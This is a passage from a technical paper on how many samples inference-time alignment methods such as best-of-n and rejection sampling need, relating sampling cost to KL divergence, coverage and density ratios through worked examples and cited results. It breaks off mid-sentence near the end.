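# The sampling cost of inference-time alignment as a function of KL divergence from the base model

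## Target distributions, KL divergence and what counts as cost

Inference-time alignment methods improve a language model's responses without changing its weights. They draw several responses to the same prompt, score them, and then select or reweight among them. In the most common version, best-of-n sampling, the system draws n responses independently and returns the one with the highest score. These methods need no training run, but the system has to generate the extra responses again for every prompt.

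The number of responses an inference-time alignment method must sample depends on how far the wanted behavior lies from what the base model ordinarily writes. It takes about ten attempts to get a suitable answer if the model gives one time in ten, and about a million if it gives one time in a million. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this distance on a logarithmic scale, and for methods that pick among complete responses, the number of samples grows roughly exponentially with it. The accuracy of this approximation depends on how the target, the distance and the cost are defined.

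### The tilted distribution

Given a fixed prompt, a language model writes its response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, but most of what follows treats the model as a single probability distribution over complete responses, which is simpler. The base model is the fixed model that responses are sampled from, and π_ref(y) is the probability that it produces response y. Settings such as temperature, which flattens or sharpens the distribution over each next token, count as part of π_ref. A reward r(y) scores each complete response. It might come from unit tests, a proof checker or a model trained on human preferences, and we assume for now that it is correct.

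Maximizing the expected reward and nothing else makes for a poor target. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the optimum then puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The usual remedy is to charge for departures from the base model:

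J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Here E_π is the average over responses drawn from π, and β > 0 sets how much extra reward is needed to justify one more unit of divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) write in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this objective is at the core of most current alignment methods, whether they train the model or only sample from it.

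The objective has an exact solution, and a few lines are enough to find it. Define the tilted distribution

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = E_{π_ref}[exp(r(y)/β)].

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Put this into the objective and the π_ref terms cancel:

J(π) = β log Z + β · E_π[log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π\*).

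A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. So π\* is the unique maximizer, and any other distribution π scores exactly β · KL(π‖π\*) lower on the objective. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to treat optimizing the objective and approximately sampling from π\* as one problem. The divergence relevant to sampling cost is instead KL(π\*‖π_ref), which measures how far the target is from the base model.

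A large β keeps the target close to the base model, while a β near zero brings back the collapse onto the top-scoring responses. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π\* as the posterior. This reading usefully separates choosing a bad target from failing to sample from a good one, and sampling cost concerns only the second failure.

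Rohatgi and colleagues allow any non-negative weight τ(y) in place of the exponential in the definition of π\*, so that π\*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · τ(y). For a hard constraint, τ is 1 on a set A of acceptable responses and 0 elsewhere. Then Z = π_ref(A), the probability that one draw from the base model is acceptable, and the target is the base model conditional on A. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Responses with a curse word get weight 0, and all others keep their relative probabilities.

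### KL divergence, for one choice and for a thousand tokens

With natural logarithms the unit of KL divergence is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Beirami and colleagues use a toy model with two equally likely responses, one with reward 0 and one with reward 1. Set β to about 0.455, so that exp(1/β) = 9. The weights are then 1 and 9, Z is 5, and the tilted distribution gives the better response with probability 0.9. Its divergence from the base model is

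0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

KL divergence depends on direction. The divergence of the base model from the target is 0.511 nats, because the average is over the base model's responses rather than the target's. Unless stated otherwise, KL divergence here means the divergence of the new distribution from the base model.

Real responses are long, and the divergence adds up over their length. A model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for each token given the ones before, so the log ratio for the response is a sum of log ratios for tokens. Averaging over responses from π gives the chain rule:

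KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_h E_π[ KL( π(· | y_1…y_{h−1}) ‖ π_ref(· | y_1…y_{h−1}) ) ].

Each term compares the two next-token distributions after the same prefix, with prefixes sampled from π. Suppose the terms average 0.01 nats, which is about the divergence between a 57/43 choice and a 50/50 one. The total is then 10 nats over 1,000 tokens and 20 nats over 2,000, where e^10 is about 22,000 and e^20 is about 485 million. A small change at each token can therefore put the target far out of reach of a method that judges only complete responses.

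Computing the divergence exactly would mean summing over every possible string. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes the usual alternative, which is to draw responses from π and average the log ratios. Single log ratios can be negative, so with few samples the average can be too, although the true divergence cannot. The paper uses the chain rule to split the divergence into next-token divergences, computes these exactly at each position of a sampled response, and proves that the resulting estimate has no more variance than the plain average.

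### Density ratios and coverage

KL divergence is an average of logarithms, and an average can hide a lot. The underlying quantity is the density ratio w(y) = π\*(y)/π_ref(y), which states how many times likelier a response is under the target than under the base model. For the tilted distribution it equals exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Two summaries of it recur in the theory of sampling cost, and both appear in Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*:

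- worst-case coverage, C_∞ = max_y w(y), the largest ratio over all responses;
- average coverage, C_avg = E_{π\*}[w(y)], the mean ratio over responses drawn from the target.

Despite the name, a large value is bad news: it means that the base model covers the target poorly. The two quantities and the KL divergence always stand in the same order:

KL(π\*‖π_ref) = E_{π\*}[log w(y)] ≤ log E_{π\*}[w(y)] = log C_avg ≤ log C_∞.

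The first inequality is Jensen's inequality applied to the logarithm, which is concave, so the average of a logarithm cannot exceed the logarithm of the average. The second holds because an average cannot exceed a maximum. All three quantities are Rényi divergences, a family that never decreases as a parameter called the order rises (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012, *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*). KL divergence has order 1, log C_avg has order 2 and log C_∞ has order infinity.

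How far apart they lie depends on the target. The table gives three cases, all in nats.

| Target | KL | log C_avg | log C_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-response model, better response at 90% | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Same model, better response always (hard constraint) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 99% ordinary responses, 1% on one response with base probability 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.17 | 13.8 | 18.4 |

Under a hard constraint, the density ratio is 1/π_ref(A) for every acceptable response, so all three quantities equal −log π_ref(A), as van Erven and Harremoës note. For such targets, e^KL is exactly the average number of draws until the first acceptable response. The last row has the smallest KL divergence of the three, but its C_∞ is a hundred million because the target puts 1% of its probability on a response that the base model almost never writes. This gap has no upper limit. *Beyond exponential tilting*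 (2026), a paper on rare-event simulation, discusses a case where KL divergence is finite but average coverage is infinite.

KL divergence can also make a target look harder to sample from than it is for some purposes. If the odd response in the last row has a 10% share of the target and a base probability of e^−200, the divergence rises to almost 20 nats. That suggests hundreds of millions of draws, even though nine in ten responses from the target are still ones the base model often produces. For this reason, several recent papers use the coverage tail, the probability under the target that the density ratio is at least some level M. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes KL divergence as the mean of the log density ratio and the coverage tail as its distribution. In the paper's experiments on a graph reasoning task, the divergence between the training data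 and the trained model grew linearly with sequence length, while the coverage tail did not depend on length. The exponential in KL is thus a first estimate of the number of draws needed, and it is more accurate when the log ratio clusters tightly around its mean.

Many of the papers state results in terms of the chi-squared divergence, but they don't all define it the same way. Van Erven and Harremoës define it as the average of (w(y) − 1)² over the base model's responses, which equals C_avg − 1. Sriraman and Block (2026) use the same definition in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Huang and colleagues multiply that average by ½, which gives ½(C_avg − 1). For the 90% target in the table, the two conventions give 0.64 and 0.32. C_avg is the same under both.

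### The cost model

A bound on cost depends on what the algorithm is allowed to do. The standard setting is the sample-and-evaluate framework, which *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) introduced in an earlier form and Huang and colleagues adapted to inference-time alignment. The algorithm can only draw complete responses from the base model, π_ref, and observe the reward and log-probability of each one. Its cost is the number of draws, N. The idea comes from optimization theory, where researchers have long counted queries to a function instead of machine operations.

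The model leaves out several things that affect hardware costs and waiting time. A response of 50 tokens counts the same as one of 5,000, scoring isn't counted, and a thousand parallel draws count the same as a thousand sequential ones, although the sequential draws keep the user waiting far longer. More important for the theory, a lower bound in this framework applies only to algorithms that follow its rules. An algorithm that can evaluate a partial response, for instance with a value function that predicts how it will turn out, has more information, so the bound need not hold for it.

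### Three tasks with different prices

The number of draws also depends on what they are for, and three tasks are easy to confuse.

Sampling the target faithfully means returning a response whose distribution is π\*, or within a stated error of it. This is the right goal when variety matters, or when a constraint should change nothing else about the output. It is demanding because even the rare parts of the target must appear in proportion. Exact rejection sampling, the classical method, needs a number of draws set by the worst-case ratio C_∞. That is around a hundred million draws for the last target in the table, though the first draw would be enough if an error of one percentage point were acceptable.

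Finding one high-reward response is a much weaker requirement than sampling faithfully from the target, because any success will do. If a single draw succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p draws on average, and a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p. The two tasks are the same under a hard constraint, since the first acceptable draw is an exact sample from the target, but they differ when rewards are graded.

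The usual measure of success at finding is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent draws succeeds. For one problem it is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and benchmarks report the average over problems, as in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026). *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, made the measure standard. Substituting a measured success rate for p underestimates pass@k on average, again by Jensen's inequality. The Codex team instead drew n = 200 programs per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed 1 − (n−c choose k)/(n choose k), the share of all k-element subsets that contain a success. This estimate is unbiased if the n programs are independent draws for the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) finds that this condition is violated when n counts the test cases of a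 single program.

Codex solved 28.8% of its problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had a success rate of 28.8%, a hundred samples would have solved practically all of them. The shortfall comes from problems with a tiny per-sample success rate p, where the chance of success rises slowly with more samples. One problem in the paper has p = 0.005, and at that rate a hundred samples include a success only 39% of the time. pass@k also requires a checker that recognizes success. For a further-trained version of Codex, choosing a sample that passed the unit tests from a hundred solved 77.5% of problems, while choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%.

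The third task is estimating the probability p of a success, which usually takes more draws than finding one. Estimating p to within about 10% of its value by counting successes takes about 100/p draws. At p = e^−10, that is 2.2 million draws, while finding a single success takes 22,000 on average. A sample with no successes hardly distinguishes a small p from a much smaller one. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) therefore treats estimating small probabilities as a separate problem and uses methods other than plain sampling.

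Importance sampling addresses the related problem of estimating an average under the target from base-model draws, by weighting each draw by its density ratio. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that in a fairly general setting about exp(KL(π\*‖π_ref)) draws are both necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate. The threshold is sharp on a logarithmic scale, in that e^(KL+2t) draws suffice and e^(KL−2t) do not, for large enough t. Past the threshold, the error can still fall slowly, since the main term of the error bound, as restated in *Beyond exponential tilting*, shrinks as the inverse fourth root of the number of draws, so halving that term takes sixteen times as many draws.

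## Exact rejection sampling and its acceptance rate

Rejection sampling turns draws from one distribution into exact draws from another by discarding some of them. John von Neumann described it in 1951, and Block and Polyanskiy (2023) note in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* that it remains popular. Applied to complete responses, it samples exactly from the tilted distribution, and there is an exact formula for the expected number of draws per accepted response.

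Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that many papers on language models use "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-n. Best-of-n always returns the highest-scoring response in its batch, whereas rejection sampling in von Neumann's sense sometimes returns a mediocre one, because the target distribution contains mediocre responses.

### The algorithm and why it is exact

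Suppose that r_max, the highest reward of any response, is available. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Draw a response y from the base model.
2. Compute its acceptance probability, exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), which lies between 0 and 1.
3. Draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1. If u is below the acceptance probability, return y. Otherwise discard y and go back to step 1.

The algorithm always accepts a response with the top reward, and it accepts 37% of responses whose reward is lower by β. It does this without computing the normalizing constant Z, which none of these steps use.

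To see that the output follows π\*, consider the chance that a single round draws a particular response y and also accepts it:

π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / exp(r_max/β) = π\*(y) · Z / exp(r_max/β).

The equality follows from the definition of π\*. Summing over y gives the probability α that a round accepts a response. Since π\* sums to 1, α = Z / exp(r_max/β), which is the same for every response. Dividing by α shows that an accepted response has distribution exactly π\*. Earlier rejections don't change this, because the probability of first accepting in round k, with response y, is (1 − α)^(k−1) · α · π\*(y), and these terms sum to π\*(y) over all k.

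### The acceptance rate

The proof has already produced the acceptance rate:

α = E_{π_ref}[exp(r(y)/β)] / exp(r_max/β) = 1/C_∞.

The second equality holds because the density ratio, exp(r(y)/β)/Z, is largest where the reward is largest. It requires that the base model can produce a response with reward r_max. The expected number of draws is therefore C_∞, the worst-case coverage. In the two-response model with weights 1 and 9, Z is 5, so the acceptance rate is 5/9 and a sample takes 1.8 draws on average.

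*Q-Probe* (Li, Jelassi and colleagues, 2024) describes the same algorithm with a bound M on the unnormalized weight exp(r/β), and gives M as the expected number of iterations. This is correct only if the weights average 1 under the base model. In general, the expected number is M/Z, where Z is that average. In the two-response model, this is 1.8 rather than 9.

The number of draws varies a good deal from run to run. Block and Polyanskiy calculate that C_∞ · log(1/δ) draws are enough to get an accepted response with probability at least 1 − δ, so 99% reliability takes about 4.6 C_∞ draws. If a system stops after N rejected draws and returns an ordinary base-model response, its total variation error (the largest error in the probability of any event) is at most (1 − 1/C_∞)^N.

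Rejection sampling requires many draws when β is small. Xiong and colleagues consider a reward gap of 1 between the best response and a typical one, with β = 0.1. The acceptance rate is then e^−10, or about 0.00005, so one sample takes about 22,000 draws. The "typical" reward here is the soft average β log Z, which is never below the ordinary mean reward. If the ordinary mean is 1 below the maximum, the acceptance rate is therefore at least e^−10.

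Their remedy is to divide the tilt into eleven milder ones, each of which would have an acceptance rate above one third. Filtering alone would still require as many draws, because the acceptance rates of the steps multiply to the original rate. Dividing the tilt reduces the number of draws only if a newly trained model can generate the draws for each next step.

### Hard constraints: the rate is exactly exp(−KL)

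Under a hard constraint, the algorithm reduces to drawing until a response is acceptable. If one draw is acceptable with probability p, every response in the target has density ratio 1/p, which gives

KL(π\*‖π_ref) = log(1/p), and the acceptance rate is p = exp(−KL).

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, prove this identity and show that log(1/p) is the smallest divergence possible for a distribution that always satisfies the constraint. For any such distribution q, KL(q‖π_ref) = KL(q‖π\*) + log(1/p). Since KL(q‖π\*) cannot be negative, filtering changes the base model's distribution as little as the constraint permits.

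They also measured two acceptance rates, using about a million draws for each. Google's small model Gemma-2B, writing 30 tokens with no prompt, included the string "amazing" in 0.23% of its texts. A version of GPT-2 trained on short stories, given a gloomy opening, wrote an ending that a classifier rated as joyful in 0.5% of its stories. These rates correspond to 6.1 and 5.3 nats of KL divergence, or about 435 and 200 draws per accepted text. Both constraints seem ordinary, but meeting them this way would take a lot of compute for a service that has to answer every request.

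The table shows how the cost grows, with a last column for a system that generates 1,000 complete responses per second.

| KL under a hard constraint (nats) | Acceptance rate | Expected draws | Time at 1,000 responses per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 2.7 | 3 milliseconds |
| 5 | 0.67% | 148 | 0.15 seconds |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 22,026 | 22 seconds |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 485 million | 5.6 days |
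| 50 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 164 billion years |

Every 2.3 nats multiply the number of draws by ten. Faster hardware helps only a little: a thousandfold increase in speed buys 6.9 nats.

### Graded rewards: exp(−KL) is only an upper limit

When rewards are graded, the log density ratio varies over the target, and its average lies below its maximum. The acceptance rate 1/C_∞ is then strictly lower than exp(−KL). The size of the gap follows from the formula for the density ratio. Since log C_∞ = r_max/β − log Z and KL = E_{π\*}[r(y)]/β − log Z,

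log C_∞ − KL = (r_max − E_{π\*}[r(y)]) / β.

The gap is the average amount by which the target's responses fall short of the best reward, divided by β. It is zero only if every response the target can produce has the same reward, as with a hard constraint.

Suppose the base model gives a good response 1% of the time, and the weight exp(r/β) is 100 for good responses and 1 for all others. Then Z = 0.01 · 100 + 0.99 · 1 = 1.99, and the target gives a good response with probability 1/1.99, or 50.25%. The divergence is

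0.5025 · log(100/1.99) + 0.4975 · log(1/1.99) ≈ 1.97 − 0.34 = 1.63 nats.

Exponentiating the KL divergence gives about 5, but C_∞ is 100/1.99, so exact sampling takes about 50 draws per accepted response. Out of 5,000 draws, about 50 are good, and the sampler keeps them all. It also keeps one in a hundred of the other 4,950, or about 50 more. About 100 responses are therefore accepted, half of them good, as the target requires. Five draws are too few, because 95% of the time they contain no good response.

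As the weight on good responses rises, the target approaches a hard constraint, and exp(KL) and the number of draws for exact sampling both approach 100. At a weight of 1,000, the KL divergence is 3.89 nats, exp(KL) is 49 and exact sampling takes 91 draws.

Any acceptance rule that examines draws in order and returns the one it stops at needs at least C_∞ draws on average. Let K be the number of draws it examines. The probability that it returns y at draw k is at most the probability that it reaches draw k, times π_ref(y), because whether it reaches draw k depends only on earlier draws. Summing over k gives π\*(y) ≤ E[K] · π_ref(y) for every y, so E[K] ≥ C_∞. Goc and Flamich (2024) prove this bound for all such rules in *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers*.

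Greedy rejection sampling, one member of the class, shows what the KL divergence does measure. It accepts each draw with the highest probability that keeps the total chance of returning that response from exceeding its probability under the target. In the example with 1% good responses, it accepts the first draw 51% of the time, which accounts for all of the target's probability on ordinary responses. In the other 49% of runs, it keeps drawing until it gets a good response, which takes 100 further draws on average. The mean number of draws is therefore 1 + 0.4925 · 100, or about 50. Flamich and Theis (2023) prove in *Adaptive Greedy Rejection Sampling* that this mean equals C_∞ exactly in general.

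The method can also be used for data compression, where a sender and a receiver share the same sequence of random draws and the sender transmits only the position of the accepted one. The average message length is at most KL + 2 log(KL + 1) plus a constant. The KL divergence thus bounds the message length, but the number of draws the sender must examine to find the accepted one depends on C_∞. A sampler must examine these draws too, so its running time also depends on C_∞.

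### Normally distributed rewards

The gap can be infinite. Suppose the rewards of base-model responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and write λ for 1/β, so that the weight is exp(λr). Then Z = exp(λ²/2), and the rewards of target responses are again normal, with the same standard deviation but mean λ. The divergence is

KL(π\*‖π_ref) = E_{π\*}[λr − λ²/2] = λ² − λ²/2 = λ²/2.

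At λ = 2 the KL divergence is 2 nats, and exp(KL) is only 7.4. But the density ratio exp(λr − λ²/2) grows without limit as r does, so there is no r_max to use in step 2 and classical rejection sampling can't be run. By the argument above, any exact rule that stops at one of its draws would need infinitely many draws on average. For this reason, Block and Polyanskiy require only a sample whose distribution is within a chosen error of the target.

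A real model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so a maximum exists, but rejection sampling can still need a very large number of draws. If the rewards look normal up to a highest value of 6, then at λ = 2 it needs an average of about e^(12−2), or 22,000, draws per accepted response. If they extend to 8, it needs about e^14, or 1.2 million. Yet only about 3 in 100,000 target responses have a reward above 6, so nearly all of the extra draws go toward getting the proportions right among responses that are almost never returned.

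Averaging over prompts has a similar effect. Suppose that half of all draws are acceptable for 99% of prompts, and one draw in 100,000 for the remaining 1%. The KL divergence averaged over prompts is 0.8 nats, from which one would expect about two draws per prompt. The actual average is about 1,000 draws, almost all of it from the hard prompts. Flamich and Theis find an extreme form of this in a standard compression problem with normal distributions, where the expected number of draws, averaged over targets, is infinite.

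### When the highest reward is unknown

A pass/fail check has an obvious maximum reward, but a learned reward model usually doesn't, so the sampler has to use a guess R for the true maximum r_max. If R is too high, the output is still exact, but the acceptance rate falls by a factor of exp((R − r_max)/β). This factor is about 20 if β is 0.1 and the guess is 0.3 too high.

Guessing too low is worse because nothing visibly goes wrong. Responses with rewards above R would need an acceptance probability above 1, so the sampler accepts them all, as if their reward were R. In the example with 1% good responses, suppose the sampler assumes a highest weight of 10 when it is really 100. It then needs only 9 draws on average, but 9% of its output is good instead of 50%. Huang and colleagues describe this using a bound M on the density ratio, which cuts the target off at M · π_ref(y). The total variation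 error of an accepted response is at most the probability removed by the cut, and more draws do not reduce it. Huang and colleagues also truncate deliberately, with a chi-squared penalty, to protect against errors in the reward model.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) brought the classical algorithm into language model training in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*. They wanted pairs of responses from the tilted distribution as training data, but did not know the maximum reward. For each prompt, they therefore drew 64 candidates from the base model and used the highest reward among them as r_max. They accepted candidates by the usual rule, removed them from the pool, recomputed the maximum and repeated until they had accepted eight.

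The best remaining candidate always passes, so every round accepts at least one. The method always uses 64 draws, and if these are too few for the target, it samples from the wrong distribution instead of drawing more. The paper's theorem shows that the method samples the target correctly as the number of candidates goes to infinity, but it doesn't bound the error with 64.

In the example with 1% good responses, the method's outputs are far from the target distribution. A pool of 64 contains no good response 53% of the time. All candidates then have equal rewards, so the method accepts the first eight it looks at, and the problem can't be detected from the 64 candidates. When there is a good response, the method accepts it and removes it from the pool, and the recomputed maximum reward drops to the level of the ordinary responses. On average, the eight outputs contain 0.64 good responses,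 or 8%, compared with 50% in the target.

The method still produced useful training data, even though its samples did not faithfully follow the target distribution. Liu and colleagues compared it with drawing pairs directly from the base model, in a test that transferred a summarizer from Reddit posts to news articles. Across three training losses, their sampling raised the win rate by 4.5 to 8.1 percentage points according to the reward model that guided the selection, and by 1.1 to 2.3 points according to a separate language model judge. The smaller gain with the separate judge suggests that part of the improvement was specific to the reward model. Xiong and colleagues warn that at very low acceptance rates, samples drawn with a fixed budget may represent the target so poorly that training on them does worse than training on the original preference data.

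## What choosing among n samples can and cannot reach

A system that has to answer promptly cannot keep sampling until one response passes a test, so it draws a fixed number of samples, n, and returns one of them. Whatever rule it uses to choose, such as a reward model, a vote, a panel of experts or rejection sampling with a fallback, n limits how far the output distribution can move from the base model's.

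### The selection limit

Draw y_1, …, y_n from the base model and return y_J, where the rule for choosing J may use all n responses, their rewards and any amount of computation or randomness. For every response y,

P(y_J = y) = Σ_j P(y_j = y and J = j) ≤ Σ_j P(y_j = y) = n · π_ref(y).

The inequality holds because "y_j equals y and the rule picks it" cannot be more likely than "y_j equals y". Block and Polyanskiy start all their lower bounds from this inequality. Under it, selection makes no response more than n times as likely as it is in a single draw. The same holds for any set of responses, so if one draw in a million contains a working proof, choosing among 1,000 draws returns a working proof at most 0.1% of the time, even with a perfect proof checker.

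If a method draws n samples from the base model and returns one of them, the output's density ratio to the base model is at most n everywhere. The output's KL divergence from the base model is the average of the logarithm of that ratio, so it is at most log n. This bound is 2.8 nats for 16 draws, 6.9 for a thousand and 13.8 for a million, and best-of-n stays somewhat below it. Exactly matching a target whose KL divergence from the base model is D nats therefore takes at least e^D draws. The bound on the density ratio is a stronger requirement, because it means n must be at least C_∞, the target's largest density ratio to the base model.

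Selection can raise an output's probability by at most a factor of n, but it can lower it by much more. A rule that avoids y returns it only if all n draws are y. With ten draws, a mistake that the base model makes half the time can fall to about one time in a thousand, provided the rule recognizes the mistake. A correct answer that the base model gives one time in a million cannot rise above one in 100,000 with the same ten draws, so making it likely takes far more draws.

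Even if the number of draws can vary, its average must be at least C_∞. Goc and Flamich show this by extending their bound for rejection samplers to rules that decide when to stop and then return any draw examined so far.

### Approximate matching and the coverage tail

Exact matching is more than most uses require. To see what n draws can do approximately, imagine the target as a bar chart over responses, with a mark on each bar at M times the base model's probability. The E_M divergence is the total height of the bars above their marks:

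E_M = Σ_y max(π\*(y) − M · π_ref(y), 0).

Every selection rule has a total variation error of at least E_n. Let A be the set of responses whose target probability exceeds n times their base probability. By the selection limit, the output falls in A with probability at most n · π_ref(A), which is E_n less than the target probability π\*(A). Total variation is the largest difference between the target and output probabilities of any set.

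The coverage tail at level M, written Cov_M, counts the whole of each bar that reaches its mark, while E_M counts only the part above. Sriraman and Block write the relation as E_M = Cov_M − M · π_ref(w ≥ M), where w is the density ratio, so E_M never exceeds Cov_M. A bound in the other direction holds too. A response with a ratio of at least kM has at least a share 1 − 1/k of its bar above the mark, which gives

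(1 − 1/k) · Cov_{kM} ≤ E_M ≤ Cov_M for every k > 1.

The two quantities are therefore equivalent up to a constant factor in the number of draws. Chen and colleagues prove a version for best-of-n with a correct reward: for any target, there is a pass/fail reward on which best-of-n's success rate is at least ½ · Cov_{2n} below the target's.

In the earlier example, 1% of draws are good and the target is 50.25% good, so E_n = 0.5025 − 0.01n as long as that is positive. Five draws, the number given by exp(KL), leave an error of at least 45 percentage points. An exact match requires at least 51 draws. A fixed batch of 70 is enough, because 50.5% of such batches contain a good response, and the rule returns one in nearly all of those cases and an ordinary response otherwise. The gap between 51 and 70 arises because some batches contain several good responses and the rule can return only one.

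### How close a sampler can come

Rejection sampling nearly reaches the limit if it cuts the target off at M times the base probability, as described earlier. One draw then passes with probability (1 − E_M)/M, and an accepted response has an error of at most E_M. Adding the chance that all n draws fail gives

error ≤ E_M + exp(−n(1 − E_M)/M).

Huang and colleagues adapt a theorem of Block and Polyanskiy to state a bound of this form for a single prompt. The second term falls below δ after about M · log(1/δ) draws. The number of draws needed for an error of ε is therefore close to the smallest M at which E_M drops to ε, except that the upper bound includes a logarithmic factor and requires E_M to fall slightly below ε.

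The table lists the fewest draws the limit allows for each of five targets. Four of the targets come from earlier sections. In the fifth, a response is 1,000 independent choices between two tokens, with probabilities of 50/50 under the base model and 57/43 under the target.

| Target | exp(KL) | Error 10% | Error 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail constraint that 1% of draws meet | 100 | 90 | 99 | 100 |
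| 1% good responses, weight 100 | 5 | 41 | 50 | 51 |
| Normally distributed rewards, λ = 2 | 7 | 45 | 400 | no finite number |
| 1,000 token choices, 57/43 | 18,600 | 2.2 million | 240 million | 8 × 10⁵⁶ |
| 99% ordinary, 1% on one response with base probability 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 100 million |

Independent draws need more than these minimums. For the pass/fail constraint, 100 draws contain no acceptable response 37% of the time, and reaching an error of 1% takes 459 draws, compared with a minimum of 99. For the normally distributed rewards, the cutoff sampler reaches an error of 1% with about 3,600 draws, compared with a minimum of 400. That number is workable, whereas exact rejection sampling cannot run on this target.

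The fourth row matters most for long responses. Exact sampling is infeasible there, and reducing the tolerated error from 10% to 1% multiplies the number of draws by about a hundred. With exp(KL) draws, the error is still at least 41%.

### What a KL divergence guarantees by itself

Often the KL divergence is the only thing anyone has measured. It does bound the coverage tail, though weakly. Chen and colleagues derive

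Cov_M ≤ KL / (log M − 1 + 1/M).

This inequality guarantees a tail below ε when M is about exp(1 + KL/ε). Because ε divides the KL divergence in the exponent, halving the tolerated error roughly squares the number of draws. Block and Polyanskiy had already obtained a bound of the same form, showing that exp(KL/ε) draws are enough for any target with that divergence, up to logarithmic factors and a constant in the exponent.

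A guarantee based on KL alone provably cannot be much better. For any error ε up to ¼ and any D above 0.31 nats, some target within D nats of the base model requires at least ½ · exp(D/(2ε)) draws. With D = 1 and ε = 0.05, this is about 11,000 draws, whereas exp(KL) is about three. The difficult target puts probability 2ε on an event that the base model almost never produces. The last row of the table has the same structure, and the inequality is almost exact there. At M = 100 million, it bounds the tail at 1.0003%, and the true tail is 1%.

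A target built this way depends on n, but Block and Polyanskiy prove in a second theorem that some fixed targets are also hard. These targets have finite KL divergence, yet their error shrinks only slightly faster than 1/log n for all large n.

Stronger measures of distance give better guarantees. If average coverage C_avg is finite, Markov's inequality gives Cov_M ≤ C_avg/M, so about C_avg/ε draws are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. Halving the error then roughly doubles the number of draws needed instead of squaring it. A bound on total variation distance alone gives no guarantee for small errors, because the target can still include responses that the base model never produces.

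### When exp(KL) is the right number

These worst cases raise the question of why exp(KL) is so often a good estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis answer it for importance sampling, where the aim is to estimate the target's average of a function f by averaging f(y) · w(y) over n base-model draws. Their theorem has two halves. If n = exp(KL + t) with t ≥ 0, the expected absolute error of the estimate is at most

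√(E_{π\*}[f²]) · ( e^(−t/4) + 2 · √P_{π\*}[log w > KL + t/2] ).

If n = exp(KL − t), consider the constant function f = 1, whose true average is 1. For any δ between 0 and 1, the chance that its estimate reaches 1 − δ is at most

e^(−t/2) + P_{π\*}[log w ≤ KL − t/2] / (1 − δ).

The theorem assumes only that the base model can produce every response that the target can. But it is informative only when both probabilities are small, which requires t/2 to exceed the usual fluctuation of log w around its mean. If that fluctuation has size s, the logarithm of the threshold lies within a few multiples of s of the KL divergence. The two-sided bound on E_M gives the same result for selection. When log w concentrates near the KL divergence, the coverage tail and the smallest possible error both drop from almost 1 to almost 0 there.

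Chatterjee and Diaconis work out a binomial example that covers the 1,000 token choices. The KL divergence grows in proportion to the number of choices, while the standard deviation of log w grows only as its square root. At 1,000 tokens the KL divergence is 9.8 nats and the standard deviation is 4.4, and at 10,000 tokens they are 98 and 14. So for long responses of this kind, KL gives the exponent of the number of draws with a small relative error. The error in the number of draws itself still grows, because one standard deviation is a factor of 82 at 1,000 tokens and about a million at 10,000. Practitioners usually plan by the variance of the estimate, which gives about C_avg draws, or 270 million at 1,000 tokens.

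The theorem leaves a band around the threshold undecided. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) settles what happens there. It studies estimates of a rare event's probability over a sequence of increasingly hard problems, each with its own number of draws n. The ratio of the estimate to the true probability converges to 1 if and only if w(y)/n converges to zero in probability, for y drawn from the target. In other words, the coverage tail above every fixed fraction of n must converge to zero.

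The KL criterion depends on the mean of log(w/n), while the exact condition depends on its distribution. Beh and colleagues show that density ratios below 1 can lower the mean by at most one nat. Any large discrepancy between the criterion and the exact condition therefore comes from very high ratios, which can occur in just a small part of the target.

### A target on which KL misleads

Let A be an event with base probability e^−100, and let the target be an even mixture of the base model and the base model conditional on A. Half the time it behaves normally, and half the time it does something that the base model essentially never does. The density ratio is about ½ · e^100 on A and exactly ½ elsewhere, so

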